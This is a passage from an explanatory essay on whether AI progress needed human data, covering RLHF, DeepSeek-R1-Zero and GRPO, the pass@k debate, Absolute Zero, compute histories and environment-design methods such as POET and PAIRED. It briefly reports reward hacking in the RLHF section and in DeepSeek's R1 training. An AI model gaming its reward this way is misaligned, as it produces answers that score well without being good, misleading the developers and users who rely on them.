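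Dreamer 4, which followed in September 2025, learned its world model from recordings of people playing Minecraft. It began by imitating the players, then improved by practising inside the model. It obtained diamonds with a keyboard and mouse without having played the real game during training. So even the line of research that had obtained diamonds from scratch used human recordings for the harder controls, although perhaps only because they were the easiest way to learn how the game works.

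None of these agents settles what general ability requires. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, which makes it a general method, but Hafner and colleagues trained a separate network for each benchmark task. VPT learned from videos of people doing many different things in Minecraft, but a user could not tell it which of them to do. When Baker and colleagues added the videos' captions to its training, they could steer it only weakly.

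## The view that pretraining comes first and reinforcement second

OpenAI's best Minecraft agent first imitated people and then improved by trial and error. Many researchers now regard this order as the general recipe. In their view, human text gives a model a starting policy that occasionally succeeds, and reinforcement learning makes it succeed more often. If they are right, learning from experience has returned as a second stage, though researchers disagree about how much it adds.

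### Priors before algorithms

Shunyu Yao, who built some of the first agents on top of language models, gives the best-known version of this view in the 2025 essay *The Second Half*. Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the agent's priors. For decades researchers worked mostly on algorithms. OpenAI then focused on environments, hoping to turn the whole web into a game that an agent could learn to play. It succeeded with Dota 2 and the robotic hand, but never came close to an agent that could use a computer, and an agent trained in one domain did not work in another. Yao thinks the missing part was the priors, which language pretraining later supplied.

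Yao's early work shows that a language prior wasn't enough by itself. In 2019 Yao trained an agent for text adventure games on top of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and could not transfer its skill to the next. Letting agents reason in words before they act later helped. An agent might reason, for example, that a dungeon is dangerous and that a locked chest may hold a weapon. In theory this should make learning harder, because it adds endless possible thoughts that change nothing in the game. Yao argues that pretraining has already made the useful thoughts likely, but admits in the essay that this doesn't fully explain why reasoning helps.

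Yao exaggerates when writing that earlier reinforcement learning experiments essentially all started from scratch, since AlphaGo and AlphaStar both began by imitating human games. The new element was a prior broad enough to serve as the starting point for programming, mathematics and web browsing.

By 2026 this order was routine. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the standard pipeline as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, then reinforcement learning. Some developers add a stage called "mid-training" between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, an Apple paper by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, argues that reinforcement learning can't reach its full potential without mid-training. In a controlled experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, *On the Interplay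 of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), mid-training plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar problems with the same amount of computation.

### From human preferences to checkable answers

Reinforcement learning first became a standard part of training language models as a way to make them helpful. A pretrained model continues text, which isn't the same as doing what a user wants, and nobody can write an exact formula for a helpful answer. But people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Researcher Nathan Lambert's talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* illustrates this with two backflips, which are easier to compare than to score.

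In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the language model can learn to write answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

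In mathematics and programming, a program can instead check the result by comparing the model's final answer with the known one or running the model's code on a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that this check gives the same score every time, uses almost no resources and has fewer flaws to exploit than a learned reward model. But it works only where a program can test for success, which rules out most open-ended requests. Reinforcement learning with these verifiable rewards became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way to train such models after pretraining.

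Only the newer method, training on verifiable rewards, comes close to what Silver and Sutton mean by experience. In RLHF, a model practises, but its reward is a prediction of human opinion. Verifiable rewards come from checks such as a test suite, which shows whether code works regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Developers still use both methods. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards also depend on large amounts of RLHF.

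### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

The most influential public demonstration was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained language model. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. Fixed rules rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning and answer between the right markers, but not for the quality of its reasoning.

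Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the results. Each answer i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose the model writes 8 answers, of which 2 are right and earn 1 point, while the other 6 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right answers somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If only 1 of the 8 had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so rare successes get a stronger push.

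If all 8 answers are wrong, or all 8 are right, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that is already right some of the time. DeepSeek used groups of 16. At that size, a model that gets a question right 15.6% of the time will have at least one success in about 93% of groups, while a model that gets it right once in a million tries will have one in only about one group in 60,000.

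GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model and penalises the model for straying from a reference copy. This penalty was looser than AlphaStar's because Guo and colleagues replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step, and wrote about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised its accuracy to 86.7%. Both scores after training are well above the average human contestant's. Its answers grew much longer during training as it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

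The "Zero" in R1-Zero recalls AlphaZero, but it means only that the model saw no worked examples between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Its initial weights came from a model trained on human text, which no doubt included many worked solutions, and the questions used in reinforcement learning came with known answers. R1-Zero even mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, because its base model had learned mainly from those two languages. Guo and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock that potential.

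The verifiable reward also improved only part of what users want. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well people might like a model's answers, R1-Zero scored 24.7%. DeepSeek then trained a second model, R1, adding thousands of sample conversations, supervised fine-tuning, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval, but its AIME score of 79.8% was only slightly higher than R1-Zero's. Much of the human preference in this training was indirect, because DeepSeek-V3 compared the pairs of answers used to train the helpfulness model. Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking.

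R1-Zero is good evidence that a language model can learn from its own attempts without being shown how to reason. But its experience was narrow. It wrote an answer, received a score and moved on to the next question, without acting on anything outside its own text.

### Whether reinforcement adds abilities or draws them out

A model that rises from 15.6% to 77.9% has become far more reliable, but it may not have learned to solve anything new. If the base model already solved most of these problems once in a hundred tries, reward may only have made its best attempts more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out to distinguish the two. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected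 value is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is 0.01, pass@1 is 1% but pass@256 is about 92%. A large k shows which problems the model can solve, even if it rarely does.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts at each problem, was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. In one experiment, they tested a model with 7 billion weights at several points in its training, on competition problems it had not trained on.

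| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school-level questions, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. Unlike the version trained by reinforcement learning, a model that imitated a stronger model's reasoning stayed ahead of its base however many attempts each was given.

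Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to the pretrained model's prior. A language model needs pretraining to find any reward at all, but pretraining also keeps nearly everything it tries close to what it has already learned. They contrast this with Go, where self-play kept improving without an obvious limit. Their result would mean that reinforcement learning has returned without the ability to discover new strategies, the ability Silver and Sutton most wanted to restore.

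The contrast with Go is not sharp, because the difference between new and old abilities is a matter of degree. An untrained Go network also gives every legal move some probability, so strictly speaking, AlphaGo Zero also only shifted probability towards games it could already have played. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would solve any problem given an astronomical number of attempts. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts.

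The main reply in 2025, ProRL, argued that longer training lets models solve some problems that their base models miss even after many attempts. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested both sides' models again. The first finding weakened the evidence for a limit. Many earlier comparisons cut answers off at a maximum length, and base models tend to write long answers. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for a trained version. Yang retested nine public models at the usual limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one showed a statistically convincing switch from ahead of its base model to behind it as attempts increased, and that result did not hold after correction for the number of comparisons.

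On 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the pattern did appear in two models with 1.5 billion weights. One was ProRL's own model, which fell behind its base model somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss. Yang also trained four small models with GRPO. Each fell behind its base model at around 200 attempts and was still behind at 4,096.

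Yang traces the loss to the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. On average, hard problems became easier. If reinforcement learning favoured easy problems over hard ones, as the usual explanation has it, two equally hard problems should change in the same way. But the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, and after ProRL's training the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The loss therefore looks more like a flaw in the training method, which other methods might avoid, than a limit set by pretraining.

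Other studies from late 2026 found mixed results. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), GRPO made a model lose 6.3% of the problems its base could solve and gain 5.4% that were new. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with a billion weights through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its pass@256 rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still conclude that training only sharpened existing abilities, because the model could already solve nearly every problem and its internal ability to recognise mistakes didn't improve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile such results. Training relies on features the base model already has, which mostly helps with easy problems. A model can learn to solve hard problems, but it often loses the ability to solve easy ones in the process, which hides the improvement.

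### Building new skills from old parts

This dispute is hard to settle with ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly what their training text contained. For *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore built a small artificial task for which they knew exactly what the training data contained. They first trained a network from random weights on strings of letters that a program had rewritten one step at a time under fixed rules. For example, "bae" becomes "bc" because "ae" contracts to "c", and then "bc" contracts to "a". In the second stage, the network had to reduce a long string to a single letter and earned a reward only if that letter was correct.

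They also capped the length of the network's answers, so that it could not solve the harder problems one step at a time. On the two hardest sets, the pretrained network failed every problem, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems from both sets within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by going from "bae" straight to "a". These shortcuts were absent from the pretraining data, and the network used them again on new problems.

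The result depended on the pretraining data. If the data rarely showed several contractions in a row, the network never reliably found the shortcuts through reinforcement learning, even when single contractions were just as common. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds procedures from components learned in pretraining.

They found much the same when a real language model, Qwen3-4B, simplified logic circuits. The model even applied one kind of shortcut that its training had never required, correctly in 7 of 9 cases. The length cap exaggerates the result, since a base model with a higher cap might have solved some of these problems step by step. But people also learn to turn long derivations into single steps, and that is a real gain in skill. The letter world also shows that, at least in a toy problem, the first stage doesn't need human text, because a program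 wrote all of its data.

Silver and Sutton expect more from agents that act in an environment than from models that answer one question at a time. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using an agent that can search a collection of text up to five times. Some questions require a chain of searches. For instance, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent first has to find out who directed the film. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 at least once, and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A version trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved 73.

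The gain over the base model is weak evidence of a new ability, because the agent gained five questions and lost one, which could easily happen by chance. There is stronger evidence of an advantage over imitation, at nine questions to one. Zhai and colleagues also found that the agent had improved mainly at using what it found, not at deciding what to search for. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that training with reward can create abilities, but attributes them to the search, interaction or new information that comes with it. On that account, the case for learning from experience depends less on reward than on giving the agent new experiences.

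### Self-play that starts from a language model

R1-Zero still needed a collection of questions with known answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed these too by having one language model write its own programming problems and then solve them. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a new short program with an input.
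2. Python runs the program to get the output, and rejects it if it crashes, uses unsafe packages or gives different results when run again.
3. The model solves three kinds of problem. It predicts the output from the program and input, finds an input that gives a known output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Python checks the answers, and reinforcement learning improves the model as both author and solver.

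The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer. If s is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, the author's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s is 0 or 1

A problem that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts gives its author a reward of 0.75, while one that it always or never solves gives no reward. XLand's task filter had a similar purpose. Zhao and colleagues say the rule favours moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for problems that the solver rarely gets right.

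They tested the models on existing benchmarks in programming and mathematics, and averaged the scores in the two fields.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat every similar model trained on human-written problems, including the best of them, which averaged 48.6. The Absolute Zero model's largest gain was in mathematics, from 23.9 to 39.1, although its reinforcement training used only programs. But part of its lead came from its starting model. The best rival started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5, and Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8 when it started from that version.

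Absolute Zero advertises "zero data", but its algorithm first requires a pretrained language model. A network with random weights would almost never write a valid Python program, so the self-play loop could not begin. The model also needed pretraining to read the tests, which are in ordinary English and mathematical notation. The gains varied widely with the starting model. Absolute Zero therefore shows that a language model can generate its own curriculum, which revives an important part of the older programmes, but not that self-play can replace human text.

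Later systems depend on human data in other ways. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions by searching, without human-written questions, but the agent searches existing documents. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended tasks that no program can check. One model writes questions and hints for another, and the reward comes from the models' own responses. This removes human raters, but it also removes the outside check that Python provided. The reward doesn't measure the consequences of an action, so it is further from Silver and Sutton's idea of experience than a test suite is.

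### Self-play in place of pretraining

A few researchers reject this order. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) proposes using reward to shape the first stage. In its main experiment, language models that easily solved simple tasks in Python and Java struggled with the same tasks in obscure programming languages. OpenAI's o1 did best, but it also did worse in the obscure languages. This is some evidence that the models of the time had learned habits tied to familiar notation, but it is little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Also, o1's lead suggests that adding reinforcement learning after pretraining had helped.

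Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went further in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by leaving human data out of the first stage. They start with two networks, a generator and a learner, both with random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal language in which any string of instructions will run, so even an untrained generator produces programs that run. The learner tries to predict each program's output one byte at a time, much as a language model predicts text.

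Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator for programs whose output would push the learner's weights in the direction they have already been moving. The idea is that useful patterns, such as copying and repetition, add up over time, while noise doesn't. They first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by producing random bytes, which teach the learner nothing.

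They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA. Its predictions improved steadily as self-play used more computation, though it had never trained on them. Random programs in the same language led to much slower progress, so the generator's curriculum mattered. Natural data played a small part, since Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the learner's errors on web text and DNA.

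The learner improved at a rate comparable to that of networks trained directly on natural data, but it didn't necessarily predict text as well. It can discover general patterns this way, but not the vocabulary of English or the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues call the work an initial proof of concept, and their longest runs used about 34 billion tokens, roughly a ninth as many as GPT-3 was trained on. If the method keeps improving at larger scale, human text might become a source of facts for a model that has already learned how to learn.

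## The view that the outcome was contingent

Self-play pretraining without human data has so far used only a fraction of the data that went into GPT-3, so nobody knows how well it would work at a larger scale. Other methods that start from scratch are also largely untested at that scale, because the large laboratories put most of their computing power elsewhere after 2020. The approach may therefore have declined less because of its limits than because of when GPT-3 appeared and what customers would pay for.

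People who call the outcome contingent, meaning that it could have gone otherwise, may be making any of three claims:

- With equal investment, reinforcement learning from scratch would have led to general AI about as quickly as language models.
- It would have led to general AI, but later.
- It would have lost ground to language models in any case, and only the date was an accident.

The history of OpenAI and DeepMind supports the claim about the date fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence about what equal investment would have achieved.

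### How OpenAI changed course

OpenAI tried early on to train agents on a wide range of tasks. In December 2016 it released Universe, a collection of about a thousand games, web pages and other programs that an agent operated through the screen, keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that an agent with enough practice on these would cope with new ones, but the project produced no such agent. Competition from language models can't explain this failure, which came years before GPT-3. But agents of that time trained with very little compute by later standards, so a larger attempt might have gone better.

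OpenAI's big success came instead in a single game, Dota 2. In *What could make AI conscious?*, a 2021 Weights & Biases podcast interview, cofounder Wojciech Zaremba recalled that Elon Musk had suggested the game, and that the team wanted one so complicated that nobody could deny their progress. Some people at OpenAI had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end, and were surprised that existing methods worked extremely well at a large enough scale.

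Zaremba also led the team behind the robotic hand, which went on to solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019. OpenAI closed the robotics programme in October 2020, according to *Bye Bye Bots*, five months after publishing GPT-3. Zaremba attributed the closure to a lack of data. The team had expected to go very far with "self-generated data and reinforcement learning", but he had come to believe that pretraining gave a model, figuratively, "100X cheaper IQ points". Robotics had nothing like web text to pretrain on. Video might have filled the gap, but Zaremba thought it would take orders of magnitude more compute, because video conveys much less per bit than text.

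Zaremba's account supports both sides. He still believed in the team's approach and thought the work would have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company, so the closure depended partly on what OpenAI was trying to build. But when the interviewer asked how he would run a robotics company, he said he would hire many people to operate robots, record a million attempts and train a model on the recordings, so even then the robots would have learned from human data.

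### How DeepMind changed course

DeepMind kept believing in agents for longer. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about the company, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with its cofounder Demis Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow. The bookseller Books Mandala's description of the book says DeepMind never saw language models as the only path to general AI, and so was "blindsided" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An online *Book Review* quotes Hassabis as reacting with the words "This is wartime". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined company released its Gemini models that December.

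DeepMind had started shifting its resources to language models well before ChatGPT made them urgent, and had been giving them its largest training runs for at least a year. In December 2021 it published Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Two days earlier it had published Student of Games, a program that used search and self-play to learn chess, Go, poker and a detective board game. Epoch AI estimates that Gopher took 17 times as much compute to train as Student of Games and 26 times as much as the XLand agent from that July.

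DeepMind's work on agents had also changed considerably by May 2022, when it published Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion weights that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted text, images, button presses and arm movements into tokens and trained the network to predict what came next, much like a language model. Gato scored at least half as well as an expert on more than 450 of its 604 control tasks.

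Gato learned entirely by imitation, but many of the experts it imitated were reinforcement learning agents that had each trained on one task. Gato therefore isn't clear evidence that agents need human data, but it does show a new use for reinforcement learning, which is to produce recordings for a network that learns by prediction. AdA took the opposite approach eight months later. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* stresses that AdA needed neither Gato's prompts nor a stock of recordings.

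### Whether learning from scratch lacked compute

If learning from scratch lost because it lacked money, its agents should have had less compute than the language models that replaced them. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in units of 10²¹ operations (single additions or multiplications). Even the estimates Epoch AI is most confident about may be off by a factor of three, according to its *Estimation*.

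| System | Year | Learned first from | Compute (10²¹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Self-play | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Human text | 1.9 |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | Human games | 110 |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | Self-play | 67 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Human text | 310 |
| XLand agent | 2021 | Generated games | 24 |
| Gopher | 2021 | Human text | 630 |
| Gato | 2022 | Recordings, text and images | 4.0 |
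| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | Text, images and other media | 50,000 |

Older estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute are hundreds of times higher than the table's figure. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that it used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That comes to about 150 in the table's units, or roughly half of GPT-3's total.

The difference probably depends on whether one counts the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. It played 29 million of them in its 40-day run, with 1,600 search passes per move, and most passes call on the network once. If a game lasts about 150 moves, then

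Playing: 29 million × 150 × 1,600 ≈ 7 trillion uses of the network

DeepMind adjusted the weights on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Learning from a position takes about three times as much work as evaluating it, so

Learning: 3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 ≈ 19 billion equivalent uses

Playing therefore took over 300 times as much compute as learning, about the size of the gap between the estimates, so AlphaGo Zero used more than 99% of its compute to produce its own training data. People had already written GPT-3's training text, so nearly all of its compute went into learning. The usual formula for a language model's training compute is 6 × weights × tokens, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives about 315 in the table's units, almost exactly the figure listed.

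AlphaGo Zero was expensive to train, even though its network did relatively little learning. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites rough estimates of training costs: $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. OpenAI put about 35 times as much compute into OpenAI Five as into GPT-2, which came out in the same year. Until 2020, then, the leading laboratories spent heavily on game-playing agents, but the agents still learned only one game at a time.

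After 2020 the balance reversed. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counts 81 models known to have used more than 10²³ operations by early 2024 and classifies 69 of them as language models. It lists no game-playing model at that scale after 2021. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for AdA, but DeepMind believed that the agent's largest network was the biggest yet trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. GPT-2, released four years earlier, was almost three times that size.

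The well-funded agents each trained on a single game, while the agents that trained on many games came later and had far less compute than the language models of their day. The from-scratch approach did not lack compute overall, but its attempts to build general agents may have had too little.

### Why text was the safer investment

Free text was only one of the advantages that language models had in 2020. Another was that their developers could forecast what more compute would buy. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as it grows. In one of them, the error L depends on the compute C roughly as

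L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute reduces the error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The formula held over many orders of magnitude, so OpenAI could be fairly sure that a much larger model would predict text better, though not which new abilities would follow. Zaremba told Weights & Biases that interest in scale came partly from safety research, when people at OpenAI tried to foresee what general AI would require.

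In 2020, nobody had a comparable formula for how general agents would improve with scale. A 2021 study measured how self-play scales in a simple board game, and AdA's scaling curves came in 2023. Larger agents might have improved just as predictably, but a laboratory deciding what to fund in 2020 had little evidence that they would. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for language models had doubled about every five months since 2009, while compute for game-playing systems showed no consistent trend. They suggest several possible reasons, including that there were few such systems and that the field had advanced less systematically in games.

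Language models could also earn money. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 from 2020, while AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar had mainly brought DeepMind publicity. Income from one model could help pay for the next, so an early lead in products could grow even if the rival method would have been better in the long run. This is probably the best argument that the outcome was contingent, because it explains how a small difference in 2020 could have become a very large one by 2023. But it doesn't explain why language models became products first, and a program that writes has many more uses than one that plays Go.

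### Why it may not have been an accident

Other laboratories turned to text quickly, which is evidence against the view that the shift depended on a few decisions at OpenAI. Epoch AI's table lists three influential networks pretrained on text in 2018: ELMo in February, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington; GPT-1 in June, from OpenAI; and BERT in October, from Google. By the end of 2022, it includes language models trained with about two-thirds or more of GPT-3's compute by companies and universities in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel.

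The later models are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because their developers had seen OpenAI's results and so were not working independently. Rahman and colleagues describe even Google's Meena, which came out four months before GPT-3, as "GPT-inspired". The 2018 models are better evidence, although their developers also read each other's papers. These models suggest that someone would soon have scaled up a pretrained language model even if OpenAI had never existed.

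Every laboratory could read about AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and several built strong Go programs of their own, but none turned the method into a general system. GPT-3 could already do many kinds of task, and more compute seemed likely to improve its performance on all of them. XLand had many games but no practical tasks such as drafting contracts or repairing software.

The high point of learning from scratch may have been more unusual than its later decline. By Rahman and colleagues' estimate, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used over ten times as much compute as any model before them. That was an unusual choice by DeepMind, which had a rich owner and a founder who loved games. If DeepMind had chosen differently, self-play might never have looked like the leading route to general AI, and its decline would have been smaller.

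### Which alternatives the record can test

The claim that only the date was accidental is the easiest to check, because we can imagine removing an event and look at what else was under way. DeepMind would still have had Gopher without ChatGPT, and Google would still have had Meena and the text models that led up to it without GPT-3. Removing either event might have kept agents like AdA a priority for another year or two, but other laboratories were already moving towards text.

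It is harder to test whether learning from scratch would have reached general AI later. A forecast would have to extend published trends, and those for general agents cover a small range of network sizes in one family of worlds. Cheaper compute would lower the cost of self-play, AlphaGo Zero's main expense, but wouldn't by itself supply more varied tasks.

The strongest claim, that equal investment would have brought equal results, has never been fairly tested. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of an agent as important as GPT-3 gives an idea of the scale of such a test, since it allowed for up to a thousand times the XLand agent's compute. Gemini 1.0 Ultra used about 2,000 times as much in 2023, so enough compute existed within two and a half years of the forecast, but Google DeepMind used it to train a language model, and the forecast remains unresolved.

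OpenAI Five and AlphaGo Zero don't settle the matter either, since neither had a wide range of tasks to learn from. They do show that compute alone wasn't enough. Defenders of the bold claim therefore have to argue that laboratories could have bought suitable training environments as well as chips. Ineffable Intelligence may eventually test the claim, though with much better hardware and tools than DeepMind had in 2021.

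### Where the four views disagree

The detour view, the human-data view, the pretraining-first view and the contingency view agree on most of this history. They differ on three questions that later evidence can help to answer:

- **Can anyone build varied enough training worlds without human data?** The bold contingency claim requires it, and so does Ineffable's plan. Sutton expects any simulator to be too small. People who think general ability needs human data expect designers to run out of variety long before they match the web.
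- **Which agents do better on the same task?** If pretraining supplies the necessary priors, agents that start from language models should win wherever exploration is hard. If they mainly had more investment behind them, their lead should shrink when both kinds of agent get similar compute and controls. Silver and Sutton expect experience to win in the end, particularly where the best strategy is one that people haven't found.
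- **Can science and mathematics do without human data?** These fields should suit learning from scratch, since experiments and proof checkers can supply rewards without a human judge. If the best systems there still start from human text, it will be harder to blame their dependence on a shortage of simulators. If they don't, human data may be necessary only for tasks that involve people.

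## Whether training worlds can be built without human data

An agent can learn only what its world rewards. Self-play made AlphaGo Zero steadily better at Go, but did not reward it for learning anything else. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), by Wang, Lehman and colleagues, says that "no amount of co-evolution with a fixed task" will produce an AI that can write poetry or invent mathematics. A general agent therefore needs a world that keeps posing new problems whose solutions are worth learning.

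Building a training world requires a large space of possible tasks and a way to find the useful ones. The bold contingency claim holds only if both can work without human data. Sutton and proponents of the human-data view doubt that they can. Proponents of the pretraining-first view suggest letting a pretrained model invent the tasks.

### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

POET, developed at Uber, trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that become harder as the walkers improve. It starts with one flat course and one walker with random weights, then repeats three steps:

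1. It makes random changes to existing courses, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. It keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, where 230 counts as success, so the course is neither hopeless nor trivial.
2. It improves each walker on its own course by trying small random variations of the network's weights and moving towards those that score well.
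3. It tries walkers on each other's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, the visitor's network replaces the resident's.

The third step matters because a walker can get stuck with a poor gait. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move forward in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and the copy eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course. After further training it scored 349 there, while the crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues turned these exchanges off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

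The POET researchers also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved. On three of these courses, the best of five walkers scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Most had learned to stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle, since falling carried a 100-point penalty. A curriculum that built up step by step to the chosen course often worked for easier courses but fell well short on harder ones. The comparison favours POET because the test courses were ones it had already solved. It is still good evidence that an indirect route can reach skills that direct training misses, but POET can't be aimed at a particular skill.

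POET generated its own obstacle courses, but only by varying five numerical settings that its designers had chosen: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness. Each setting had a maximum value. POET could therefore make a gap wider than any before it, up to that maximum, but it could not add a new kind of obstacle, such as a door.

### Mazes chosen by regret

POET's score limits were also set by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced such limits with a rule that adjusts itself. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. A designer network builds a maze by placing the walls, the goal and the starting point. Two other networks, the protagonist and the antagonist, then try to solve it. The designer's reward is the protagonist's regret, which the method estimates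 as

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

where U is the reward that each network earns in the maze. AdA's training later used regret too, but PAIRED has the antagonist stand in for the ideal player.

Suppose the designer can choose between two mazes. In maze A, a wall seals off the goal, so both players earn 0 and the regret is 0. In maze B, the antagonist earns 0.8 and the protagonist 0.1, so the regret is 0.7. PAIRED's designer is rewarded for regret, so it chooses maze B. A designer rewarded only for making the protagonist fail would choose maze A, where the protagonist can't learn anything. Once the protagonist also earns 0.8 in maze B, the regret falls to 0 and PAIRED's designer has to find a harder maze.

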